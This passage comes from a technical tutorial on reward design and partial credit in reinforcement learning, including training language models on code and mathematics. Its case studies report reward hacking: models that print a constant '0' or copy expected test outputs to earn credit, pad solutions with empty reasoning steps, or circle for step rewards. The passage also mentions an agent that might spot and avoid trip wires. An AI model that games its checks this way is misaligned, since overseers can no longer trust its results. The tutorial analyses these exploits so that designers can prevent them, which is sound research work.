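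The argument is simplest for policies that can depend on the past. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. An agent that follows the best policy in a fraction of episodes and the worst in the rest can achieve any return in between. Under each reward, some mixture of this kind therefore has the same return as any given third policy. If the two rewards require different mixtures, a mixture halfway between them has a higher return than the third policy under one reward and a lower return under the other, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. If the mixtures are always the same, the rewards rank all policies identically. In the grid example, opening the door and stopping has the same return as following the best policy in 0% of episodes under the original reward and 30% under the capped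 one, and the 15% agent is halfway between. The proof for stationary policies is longer and uses the fact that expected return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that only three kinds of change to a reward preserve its ranking of all policies: potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. For example, if a single action succeeds 60% of the time, giving 0.6 for taking it ranks policies the same way as giving 1 for success. Together, the two theorems imply that capped partial credit is generally hackable with respect to the original reward, whereas a correctly built potential isn't.

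The theorem doesn't show that training will find an exploit, as Skalse and colleagues stress, and they call their definition "arguably too strict". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical threshold, under which reward hacking occurs only if the training reward correlates with the true reward under a chosen base policy and the trained policy does worse than that base policy on the true reward. An agent that learns the door route and succeeds 60% of the time is reward hacking if the base policy always takes the window, which succeeds more often, but is an improvement if the base policy succeeds only 30% of the time.

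The result is also less restrictive for a finite list of policies, where useful unhackable rewards always exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean three rooms, each worth 1. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms earns more reward while cleaning fewer rooms. Rewarding it for only the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic alone then earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms. Before training, a designer can compare a short list of behaviours in this way.

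### Scripting exploits before training

The following procedure tests a reward without assuming that the designer has found every exploit:

1. Write a script for each suspected exploit, with at least one of each kind, and for honest success, honest failure and doing nothing.
2. Run each script through the actual reward code, and compute its discounted return under the original reward and under the full reward. Where the outcome depends on chance, average over many runs.
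3. Check that the full reward ranks the scripts as the designer would.
4. Train an agent briefly, logging its success rate and its intermediate reward separately.
5. Turn any new bad behaviour into a script, and repeat.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) gave an example of the third step. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine published reward functions for which they could estimate both returns, seven gave the car that crashed the higher return. They computed these returns without discounting, although nearly all the projects discounted rewards in training.

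A designer can also calculate how much risk a reward encourages. If a safe option returns G_safe, and a gamble returns G_win or G_lose, the two have equal value when the gamble succeeds with probability

p = (G_safe − G_lose)/(G_win − G_lose).

In the grid with milestones totalling 0.5, this is (1 − 0.5)/(1.5 − 0.5) = 50%. The agent would take any door route that works more than half the time, even though the window always works. The figure rises to 70% with milestones totalling 0.3, and to 100% with outcome-gated credit or shaping.

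Knox and colleagues applied this test to the nine driving rewards. None required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Under the strictest reward, driving was still worth as much as staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

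They also suggest a test for bad behaviour that appears during training. The designer takes a recorded episode, edits it as little as possible to remove the behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the bicycle's return is higher with a lap than without it, the reward encourages circling.

With many scripts, a single score can summarise the comparison. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, as *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) explains. Without ties, it is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the designer ranks the window route first, the door route second, and opening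 the door and stopping third. Milestones totalling 0.5 reverse one of the three pairs, so the score is (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33.

A reward can have a high score and still contain a serious exploit. With 20 behaviours there are 190 pairs, and one reversed pair gives a score of 0.99, but an agent may settle on the behaviour that is ranked too high in that pair. The designer should therefore check each reversal as well as the score.

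### What to log during a probe

A short training run can find exploits that nobody thought to script a test for. Logging success and partial credit separately matters because either one can raise the total reward. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications on driving and were confident that 13 of them used shaping. They examined eight of those 13 closely, and none explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward.

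The logged success rate usually comes from the same check that awards R, so an agent that bumps the wall behind the goal appears in the log as a success. To detect this, the designer needs an independent check, such as a second sensor or a person who watches a sample of the episodes logged as successes. Amodei and colleagues also suggest trip wires, which are plausible weaknesses that the designer introduces deliberately and monitors to catch an agent that exploits them. They warn that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it.

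A probe that finds no exploits doesn't guarantee that longer training will be safe. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which true performance rose along with the training reward, then suddenly collapsed while the training reward kept rising. The same logs are therefore worth keeping throughout training.

### An agent that walked in circles

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, used probes to find and repair bad partial credit. They had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write reward functions for small grid tasks, then trained agents on them with PPO. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave it 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent learned to walk in circles. It collected a high total reward but succeeded only about 5% of the time. With their γ of 0.99, the per-step limit for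 a success reward of 1 is 0.01, so comparing the step reward with this limit would have revealed the problem before training.

Their refinement method trains an agent for 500 episodes and then checks two main warning signs:

- If the mean total reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%, the agent may be accumulating partial credit without finishing.
- If the mean total reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, the partial credit may be too weak to guide the agent.

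The language model receives its previous code, the results and any warnings, then revises the reward. After at most three rounds, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes.

In one example, the first reward function gave 0.2 for the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. The probe succeeded 29% of the time. The model then removed the holding bonus and added credit for getting farther across the grid, which raised the success rate to 67%. After further revisions, the final agent succeeded 99% of the time.

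The threshold of 0.5 would miss some exploits under a cap. If B = 0.3 and R = 1, an agent that succeeds less than 20% of the time averages less than 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the first warning cannot appear, even if the agent collects all the intermediate reward and stops. A designer who uses a cap should instead compare the average intermediate reward with B. If the average is close to B while the success rate stays low, the agent is probably stopping short or faking milestones.

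#### The main results

The table shows average success rates over the last 100 training episodes, with ten runs for each entry. "One attempt" means the language model wrote the reward once, without feedback.

| Task | Success reward only | One attempt | After refinement | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
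| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Partial credit helped greatly in DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, two three-stage tasks where agents rarely succeeded without it. Extra training doesn't explain this, because agents with only the success reward reached 4.7% and 12.9% when given as many episodes as the refinement method used in total. In LavaGap and FourRooms, where agents succeeded fairly often without partial credit, every shaped reward had a lower average than the success reward alone. Designers should therefore always include the success reward alone in the comparison.

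These experiments don't compare a cap with potential-based shaping. Wang and colleagues note that their generated rewards don't have to follow the potential-based form and don't guarantee policy invariance.

#### False alarms and short probes

The warning about high reward and low success was sometimes wrong. In a test with three runs per task, removing it raised the average success rate in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, and in DoorKey-8×8 from 93% to 95%. Wang and colleagues think the warning prompted unnecessary changes to rewards that were working. An agent can have high partial credit and few successes simply because it is partway through learning.

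The warning failed completely on two simulated running and hopping tasks that have no success criterion. The recorded success rate was always zero and the mean reward was around 2,000, so the warning appeared in every round, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward. Replacing the warning with a check for falling or stagnating returns stopped the false alarms but did not robustly improve results.

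Longer probes seemed to help in KeyCorridor, where the final success rate averaged 49% with 300-episode probes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800. In DoorKey-8×8, the figures were 67%, 100% and 98%, and the first was low because one of the three runs failed completely. The samples are small, and the default method's average in KeyCorridor ranged from 35% to 87% across the paper's experiments, so differences between probe lengths or thresholds there could easily be due to chance.

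#### How much the feedback contributed

The main results overstate the benefit of the probe, because the refinement prompts also included general advice that the one-attempt prompt lacked. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison, in which both methods received a full description of the task's interface and the same advice. The advice was to prefer one-time milestones, use the interface correctly, and keep partial credit noticeable but secondary to success. They tested three language models, with ten pairs of runs for each row, and both runs in a pair started from the same reward function.

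| Language model | Task | One attempt with advice | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the smallest corrected p-value was 0.75. The clearest improvement, for Opus 5 in KeyCorridor, came from four of the ten pairs, while the other six tied. Refinement may still help when the first reward function is bad, but results vary too much for ten pairs to establish this.

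General advice may account for much of the original improvement. In a separate test, the language model received the probe results with a list of common mistakes but no specific warnings. It reached 87.6% in DoorKey-8×8 and 70.7% in KeyCorridor, compared with 68.6% and 11.5% with the results alone. Adding the specific warnings raised these to the 97.6% and 86.7% in the main results, but neither increase was statistically significant.

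## Partial credit when training language models

In reinforcement learning for language models, the prompt is the starting state, each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes is an action, and a complete answer is an episode. For programming and mathematics, the success reward usually comes from an automatic check that runs the program on test cases or compares the final answer with a known one. A model may fail nearly every attempt at a hard problem, so partial credit is tempting. All the calculations below use γ = 1.

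### Programs that print "0"

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write programs in less common languages such as Lua and Fortran. A program earned 1 if it gave the right output on every test and 0 otherwise. In a side experiment with Lua, they also gave 0.2 to any program that ran without an error but printed a wrong answer. This is outcome-gated credit with R = 1 and a cap of 0.2.

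The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed every test. The Codeforces problems come from the same collection as the training problems, while LiveCodeBench is a separate benchmark.

| Training reward | Held-out Codeforces problems | LiveCodeBench problems |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 24.76 | 23.00 |
| With partial credit, run 1 | 13.33 | 18.57 |
| With partial credit, run 2 | 15.62 | 20.16 |

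The LiveCodeBench difference could be due to chance, since two other success-only runs at the same settings scored 19.87 and 21.58. The drop on Codeforces is much larger, but it is based on only 105 problems and a single success-only run.

The training records support the researchers' view that the models had learned to exploit the partial credit. The average reward from partial credit rose faster than that from success. In the answers the researchers inspected, the models often announced a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a constant such as "0". When the researchers tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which appear in the prompt, models tended to copy the expected outputs into the program. Of the four kinds of exploit, printing "0" is an example of stopping short of success, and copying the outputs is an example of faking a milestone.

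#### Why the cap didn't prevent it

A program that prints "0" almost always runs, so it reliably earns 0.2. An honest attempt earns 1 if it succeeds, 0.2 if it runs but gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it crashes or times out. If it succeeds with probability p and crashes or times out with probability c, its average return is p + 0.2(1 − p − c). This is more than 0.2 only if 0.8p > 0.2c, or

p > c/4.

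Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts and crashes in 40%. Trying to solve it earns 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.16 on average, so the model does better by printing "0", which earns 0.2. This is the same comparison of B with p*R, adjusted for the credit that genuine attempts earn when they run but fail.

The bound for outcome-gated credit allows an even larger fall in the success rate. If a known policy succeeds 24.76% of the time, the bound guarantees only that the optimal policy succeeds in at least (0.2476 − 0.2)/0.8 ≈ 6% of attempts. The bound doesn't guarantee any success on a problem that the model can solve less than a fifth of the time.

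#### Learning without partial credit

The same project shows that a very low success rate doesn't always require partial credit. On the Fortran training problems, the original model passed all the tests in only 0.09% of attempts. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues showed some of the model's faulty programs to another language model, asked it for general advice on writing Fortran, and added the advice to every training prompt. With a reward for success only, the original model then averaged a 6.64% success rate during training. Afterwards it solved about 15% of the LiveCodeBench problems without the advice, up from nearly zero. The first few training steps produced no reward, but the 5,369 training problems were varied enough for some successes to appear.

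### How group-relative training can cancel a cap

*Agnostics* used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the best-known form of group-relative training. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt gets an advantage,

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward)/(the group's standard deviation).

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, so it also removes the difference in size between partial credit and success. The table shows this for groups of eight attempts.

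| Rewards in the group | Advantage of a success | Advantage of 0.2 | Advantage of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 1, four of 0 | +1 | – | −1 |
| Four of 0.2, four of 0 | – | +1 | −1 |
| One of 1, four of 0.2, three of 0 | +2.52 | −0.08 | −0.73 |
| One of 1, two of 0.2, five of 0 | +2.55 | +0.08 | −0.54 |

In the second group, a program that prints "0" gets the same advantage as a correct program in the first group. Cutting the credit from 0.2 to 0.02 would not change that advantage, because the mean and standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. The cap therefore does not affect the size of the advantage in a group without a success.

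One success restores the ranking, but it doesn't always make partial credit unattractive. An attempt that earns B is below average only if the group's mean reward is above B. If s attempts succeed and z attempts earn nothing, this means

s(R − B) > zB.

With B = 0.2 and R = 1, the number of successes must exceed a quarter of the number of zeros, the same threshold as p > c/4. The third group meets this threshold, but the fourth doesn't.

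*Agnostics* used groups of 32 attempts, where a single success is below the threshold if more than four attempts earn nothing. If one attempt succeeds, 15 earn 0.2 and 16 earn nothing, the success has an advantage of 4.7 and each of the 15 has an advantage of 0.4. The advantages of the 15 add up to 6.1, which is more than the advantage of the success.

Groups without a success are common on hard problems. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts produces no success in 0.99^32 = 72% of groups of 32. If only success is rewarded, every attempt in those groups gets the same reward, so they have no effect on training. With partial credit, they push the model at full strength towards earning that credit.

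This may have contributed to the result with the Lua programs, but the researchers didn't isolate its effect by repeating the experiment without the division. A guaranteed reward of 0.2 can be worth more than a small chance of 1 under any training method, so the result could have happened without the division.

A designer can restore the cap's effect in several ways. One is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. This gives advantages of ±0.5 in the first group and ±0.1 in the second, so success again counts five times as much. The designer could also give partial credit only in groups with at least one success, or calculate the advantages from success alone and then add a limited amount of partial credit. With any of these methods, the designer still needs to compare B with p*R.

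### Larger credit for less progress

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, gave much more partial credit for programs. They had found that about a quarter of failed programs printed nothing, often because the model had left out a print statement, and they wanted to distinguish such near misses from nonsense. Their score for correctness has five stages:

| What the program does | Score |
|---|---|
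| Has a syntax error | 0 |
| Has valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes some or all tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × the fraction passed |

The final reward is 0.6 times this score plus 0.4 times a security score, which is 1 if an automatic checker finds no risky code. A harmless program that prints "0" therefore earns at least 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76, and a perfect program earns 1.

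On the correctness score alone, a program that prints a constant earns 0.6, which is more than a fairly capable model averages with honest attempts. The best model in the benchmark passed every test on 14.3% of problems and wrote invalid syntax on 16.6%. Even if all its other programs printed something and so earned 0.6, its average score would be 0.143 + 0.691 × 0.6 = 0.56, ignoring credit for passing only some of the tests.

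The experiment was too small to show whether a model would learn this. Sijwali and Saha tested each model on 20 problems. Their best variant wrote valid syntax for 60% of them, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on one problem, up from none. Two other variants wrote valid syntax less often than the starting model. The paper has no controlled comparison with a success-only reward, which they list as future work.

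The reported average rewards of 0.40 and 0.41 also don't fit the staged score. If all programs pass the security check and 45% have valid syntax, the average must be at least 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.45. The reported averages seem to count only the tests passed.

### Milestones that another model inserts

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) used far smaller partial credit in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write programs for Kaggle data-science competitions. Each program has to load data, train a machine-learning model and save its predictions, and an error at any stage can prevent a valid submission.

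To measure progress, a second copy of the original model adds print statements to the program before it runs. These report milestones such as importing the libraries, loading the data, and building and training a model. The scoring code then searches the output for the expected messages. A program that fails completely earns −10, each expected message found adds 0.1, and a valid submission earns its competition score, generally between −1 and 1.

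With five milestones, a failed program earns at most −9.5. Measured from −10, the partial credit totals at most 0.5, and a valid submission is usually worth at least 9. A policy that produces valid submissions 6% of the time therefore earns more on average than one that always collects all the milestones but never finishes. In *SecureCodeRL*, by contrast, going from a wrong answer to a perfect program adds less reward than printing anything at all.

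Yang and colleagues stress that the model in training must not add the print statements itself, because it could then earn credit by writing the messages without doing the work. A second copy adds them instead, and it stays fixed so that training can't teach it to cheat. But as the paper describes the scoring, searching the output doesn't show which model wrote a message. If the agent happened to print the expected words itself, it could still fake a milestone, though each one would earn only 0.1.

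The cap can also fail because of the scale of the competition scores. Some competitions are scored by error, where lower is better, so the researchers reverse the sign to obtain a reward. In one of these, the untrained model's submissions had an error of 11.48. A valid submission of that quality would earn −11.48, which is less than a program that fails completely earns. A designer therefore has to compare partial credit with the worst valid score rather than a typical one.

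In the three competitions where the paper compares training with and without the milestones, average scores rose faster with them. Training runs without the milestones more often failed to produce any valid submission. Across 12 competitions, the trained model outperformed the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 22%, but that result also reflects other changes to the training method.

The milestones don't change how valid submissions rank against each other. In a competition to extract the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment, one agent trained without the milestones used no machine learning. It wrote the competition's similarity measure into its program and searched the test input for the best phrase. Milestones for loading data and training a model might help an agent find a better approach, but the agent gets no reward for them once its submission is valid.

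### Rewarding each step of reasoning

Mathematical reasoning has no natural intermediate milestone comparable to a program compiling. Researchers instead use process reward models, which estimate whether each step of a solution is correct. Each step's score usually lies between 0 and 1. If the training reward is the sum of these scores, the language model can increase its reward by writing more steps.

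Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO, rewarding correct answers and adding a process reward model's score for every step. The trained model learned to write long strings of short, empty steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one example, steps such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing" scored only 0.12 and 0.13, yet the total return reached 146.42. A correct answer was worth 5 in their main experiments, so about 40 such steps would match it.

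This is the same exploit as the circling bicycle's, and giving empty steps lower scores would only increase the number of steps it needs. Gao and colleagues also examined two simple corrections on artificially padded solutions, dividing the total score by the number of steps and subtracting a penalty for each step. With either correction, some kinds of repetition could still score higher than the original solution.

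#### Clip and Delta

Their remedies are called Clip and Delta. Write r_k for the process reward model's score at step k of a solution with K steps. Clip subtracts a threshold η and removes anything positive:

min(r_k − η, 0).

A good step earns nothing and a poor one earns a penalty, so extra steps can never raise the total. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step:

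r_k − r_(k+1) for steps before K − 1,

r_(K−1) for step K − 1, and 0 for the last step.

The last step earns only the success reward, and the Delta rewards telescope to r_1.

The table applies both methods to a four-step solution. The last column shows potential-based shaping with the same scores as potentials, where the potential is zero before the first step and at the end.

| Step | Score | Clip, η = 0.7 | Delta | Potential-based shaping |
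|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| 4 (answer) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Total | 3.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

#### How Delta differs from potential-based shaping

Delta looks like potential-based shaping, but it subtracts in the opposite direction. When the rewards are added up, potential-based shaping leaves only the potential of the prompt, which the model can't influence, while Delta leaves the score of the model's own first step. Delta's total is therefore ordinary partial credit capped at 1, which is a fifth of the success reward in these experiments.

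The effect on individual steps is more important, because PPO credits each step with the rewards from that point onwards. Under Delta, these add up to r_k plus the success reward, so training favours steps that score well. Under potential-based shaping, they add up to the success reward minus r_(k−1). Because r_(k−1) is already fixed when the model starts writing step k, subtracting it can't favour one continuation over another.

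Delta also leaves the model a small incentive to delay its answer. Suppose the model has written three steps and can give its answer or first insert a filler step that scores 0.9. From that point on, answering immediately earns only the success reward, while adding the filler first earns 0.9 more. The filler doesn't increase the total reward for the solution, because it lowers the reward for step 3 by 0.9. But step 3 comes before the filler, so PPO doesn't include that loss in the filler's return.

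Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive. The clipped score of a filler step is at most zero, so inserting one gives no higher return than answering immediately. This is a reason to use both, even though Delta alone limits the total.

#### Results

The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. In the first results column, the model always picks its most likely next token, and in the second it samples from its probabilities.

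| Reward | Most likely answer | Sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

An epoch is one pass through the training problems. Training on the raw scores left the model worse than before, and both remedies prevented that. Their advantage over training with the success reward alone is much smaller. Gao and colleagues compared the combination with success-only training on six models. On MATH, the change ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points for the most likely answer and from +0.4 to +1.8 for sampled answers. The evidence that bounding step rewards prevents a collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that step rewards are worth adding.

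They also tried an outcome reward model, which estimates whether the whole answer is correct. It made almost no difference (30.57% for the most likely answer), probably because the exact check already supplies that information.

### Why a potential adds nothing to whole-attempt training

GRPO in its usual form gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, based on the attempt's total reward. A correctly built potential adds −Φ(prompt) to that total. Since all attempts in a group start from the same prompt, the group's mean changes by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes it. The standard deviation doesn't change, so the advantages are the same as they would be without shaping, and the potential has no effect on training.

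Suppose all eight attempts at a problem fail, but four of them complete half of the solution, and a designer would like to reinforce those four. With a correct potential, which is zero at the end of every attempt, all eight have the same total reward, so every advantage is zero. If the potential stayed above zero at the end of the four better attempts, they would have a higher total, but this would be ordinary partial credit, and normalisation would again scale the advantages to +1 and −1.

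Partial credit can therefore help whole-attempt training only if it changes how attempts compare, and that change can also bias the comparison. A potential can help only when training evaluates steps separately, as PPO does. Even then, it mainly affects how quickly and reliably the algorithm estimates each step's value.

### Scoring by the weakest step

Another way to keep a model from gaining reward by repeating steps is to score a solution by its lowest-scoring step instead of the sum of its step scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2026) proposes this method under the name PURE. The four-step solution above would score 0.6. Adding a step that scores 0.98 leaves this unchanged, while adding one that scores 0.13 lowers it to 0.13. The score also cannot exceed 1, however long the solution is.

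But the minimum can only fall as the solution gets longer, which encourages the model to write fewer and safer steps. If a correct answer adds 5 to the reward, a trivial solution that scores 0.98 and never succeeds beats a real attempt that scores 0.6, unless the real attempt succeeds more than 0.38/5 = 7.6% of the time. Scoring by the weakest step stops the model from collecting credit repeatedly, but the model can still gain by stopping short.

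### Crediting the work before the first mistake

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a wrong answer credit only for the part before its first mistake. A second language model, the teacher, solves the problem, compares its solution with the student's and identifies the first wrong step. If the teacher's own solution is wrong, training falls back on ordinary GRPO.

The method first calculates the usual GRPO advantages from success alone. Call them A_cor for correct attempts and A_inc for incorrect ones. It then assigns each token one of three values:

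- A_cor − b in a correct attempt;
- λA_cor − b in an incorrect attempt, before the first mistake;
- A_inc − b from the first mistake onwards.

The constant b makes the average over all tokens in the group zero, and λ sets the amount of credit for correct work in a failed attempt. For example, suppose 3 of 12 attempts succeed, all attempts have the same length, and every mistake comes halfway through. With λ = 0, b is 0.22, and each token gets 1.52 in a successful attempt, −0.22 before the mistake in a failed attempt, and −0.79 after it. Ordinary GRPO would give each token 1.73 in a successful attempt and −0.58 in a failed one. The correct half of a failed attempt still gets a negative value, but a much smaller one than the half after the mistake.

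Because λ is a fraction of A_cor, this cap applies after normalisation, so dividing by the standard deviation can't cancel it. The method also ignores groups in which every attempt fails. This avoids rewarding partial credit at full strength in those groups, but the model then learns nothing from problems it never solves.

#### The two conditions

Han and colleagues give two conditions that together prevent a model from gaining by writing longer answers, for groups in which b is positive. Only one of them makes a correct attempt outrank an incorrect one. It compares their advantages summed over all tokens, and it holds if

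λ < L_cor/L_max,

where L_cor is the average length of correct attempts and L_max is the maximum length. In their training, the ratio was about 0.3. To see why length matters, suppose λ = 1. Tokens before a mistake then count as much as tokens in a correct attempt, so a failed attempt with 4,000 such tokens has a larger total than a correct attempt of 1,200. Since the condition uses the average length, an unusually short correct attempt could still rank lower.

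The other condition, λ ≤ b/A_cor, prevents an incorrect attempt from raising its total by adding more text before the mistake. In practice b was about 0.05, so λ has to be close to zero. The researchers note that training can work without this condition, because a longer correct section may reflect real progress. They chose λ = 0, which satisfies both conditions.

The method also treats any attempt that reaches the length limit as wrong from its first token, because a teacher might find no mistake in a long, unfinished attempt.

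The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.68% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.66% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.67% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 63.98% | 1,959 |

Answers became much longer at λ = 1, as the analysis predicts. But λ = 0.5 breaks both conditions and still gave better accuracy than GRPO, and answers lengthened no more than at λ = 0. The conditions are therefore conservative, since breaking them does not always make training fail.

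The teacher's extra information explains only part of the improvement. Accuracy was 62.37% when the teacher judged only whole attempts, so most of the gain came from locating the mistake. The programming results are less consistent. With the same teacher, locating the mistake raised one student model's average from 24.83% to 25.96%, but another scored about 24.9% with or without it.

The method also depends on the teacher having a correct solution. In a test on 100 human-checked answers, three teachers with a correct reference solution agreed with the automatic check on 91% to 93% of them. With an incorrect reference, agreement fell to between 51% and 81%.

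### Partial credit before training on success

In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) target the problems that *Cliff* ignores. They selected problems that their starting model had failed to solve in 64 attempts, and trained the model in two stages. In the first stage, it earned credit for progress towards a written reference solution. In the second, it earned a reward only for correct answers.

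A copy of the starting model acts as a judge, comparing each attempt with the reference solution and scoring it from 0 to 1. The model in training never sees the reference. One version of the method uses the score of the whole attempt with GRPO, where normalisation again makes the absolute size of the credit irrelevant. The other version scores the attempt after each segment. If s_t is the score after segment t and T is the number of segments, the advantages are

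s_t − s_(t−1) for every segment after the first, and

s_1 − s_T for the first segment.

These terms add up to zero, because the differences sum to s_T − s_1. They are the same terms as in potential-based shaping with a potential of zero at the start, except that the final deduction of s_T is applied to the first segment instead of the last. Each segment is trained on its own term, so the credit influences the model and the usual proof of policy invariance doesn't apply. The terms would have no effect if training compared only whole-attempt totals.

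With the deduction moved, training can discourage the opening of an attempt that ended well. For example, scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 after three segments give advantages of −0.75, +0.25 and +0.5. Training can also encourage the opening of an attempt that got worse, as when scores of 0.5 and then 0.25 give advantages of +0.25 and −0.25. Xiang and colleagues chose this form because using s_1 alone would let the first segment dominate the update.

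The model also controls the number of segments, because the method splits an attempt wherever the model writes a particular heading mark. An attempt without any marks is a single segment, so its advantage is s_1 − s_1 = 0, however good or bad it is. Designers using this kind of credit should log the number of segments alongside the scores.

The researchers report that this first stage prepared the model for success-only training better than three alternatives: imitating the reference solutions, using a success-only reward from the start, and a form of self-distillation in which the model learns from a version of itself that is given the reference. As with an exploration bonus that fades to zero, the success-only stage has to be long enough to correct any bad behavior learned in the first stage. It lasted 500 updates here, compared with 230 for the first stage.

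## Choosing a reward design for a given task

The table compares the designs on the grid with the window and the door. It shows the average return of four behaviours with γ = 1, R = 1, and rewards of 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door. In the last column, the agent earns the key reward every time it picks up the key.

| Behaviour | Success reward only | One-time milestones | Outcome-gated credit | Potential-based shaping | Repeatable key reward |
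|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the window route | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Takes the door route | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Opens the door and stops | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Picks up the key 20 times | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 |

The window is the best choice under the success reward alone, outcome-gated credit or potential-based shaping, although outcome-gated credit halves its lead over the door. One-time milestone rewards make the door the best choice. If the agent can collect the key reward repeatedly, 20 pickups earn 20 × 0.2 = 4, and each further pickup adds 0.2.

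These figures assume that the agent must commit to one route. If it could collect both milestones and then walk back to the window, it would earn 1.5 with one-time milestones and always succeed. The milestones would then cause a detour instead of making the agent fail four times in ten. Designers should include such mixed behaviours when they compare rewards.

The right design depends on how the agent learns as well as on these returns. Milestones have no advantage over the success reward in the returns alone, but the returns don't measure how long an agent takes to find the window. A random agent might reach it once in a million attempts.

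### Six questions to answer in order

Here p* is again the highest achievable success rate.

| Question | Design that fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the agent already succeed often enough to learn? | If so, the success reward alone | Learning may start more slowly |
| 2. Does partial completion have value of its own? | If so, a reward equal to that value, with no cap | Possibly fewer full successes |
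| 3. Can the agent repeat or fake a milestone? | If so, one-time rewards with reliable checks, or a potential | More to record and verify |
| 4. Does the algorithm use the reward from each step? | If not, outcome-gated credit, with the cap from question 6 | Some bias if the best policy can fail |
| 5. Is a usable potential available? | If so, potential-based shaping | Effort or computation to obtain it |
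| 6. How likely is success at best? | If almost certain, outcome-gated credit; if not, a cap well below p*R | A small cap gives weak guidance |

### When success alone is enough

Laud and DeJong's reward horizon helps explain when partial credit speeds up learning. A task has a reward horizon of H if, from any state the optimal policy visits, an agent can find the best first move by comparing only the returns over the next H moves, and those returns are not too noisy. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with H, which is why a random agent finds the key much sooner than the window.

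One experiment tested the effect of delaying shaping rewards on a simulated two-legged walker, with about 30 actions per episode. The agent received the average value of a shaping reward that already worked well, either after every action, every 5 actions or every 15. It needed 1,400 episodes to reach an average of 11 metres with rewards after every action, 2,700 with rewards every 5 actions and 4,500 with rewards every 15, compared with 7,000 without shaping. Learning was therefore about three times slower when the same guidance came every 15 actions instead of after each one.

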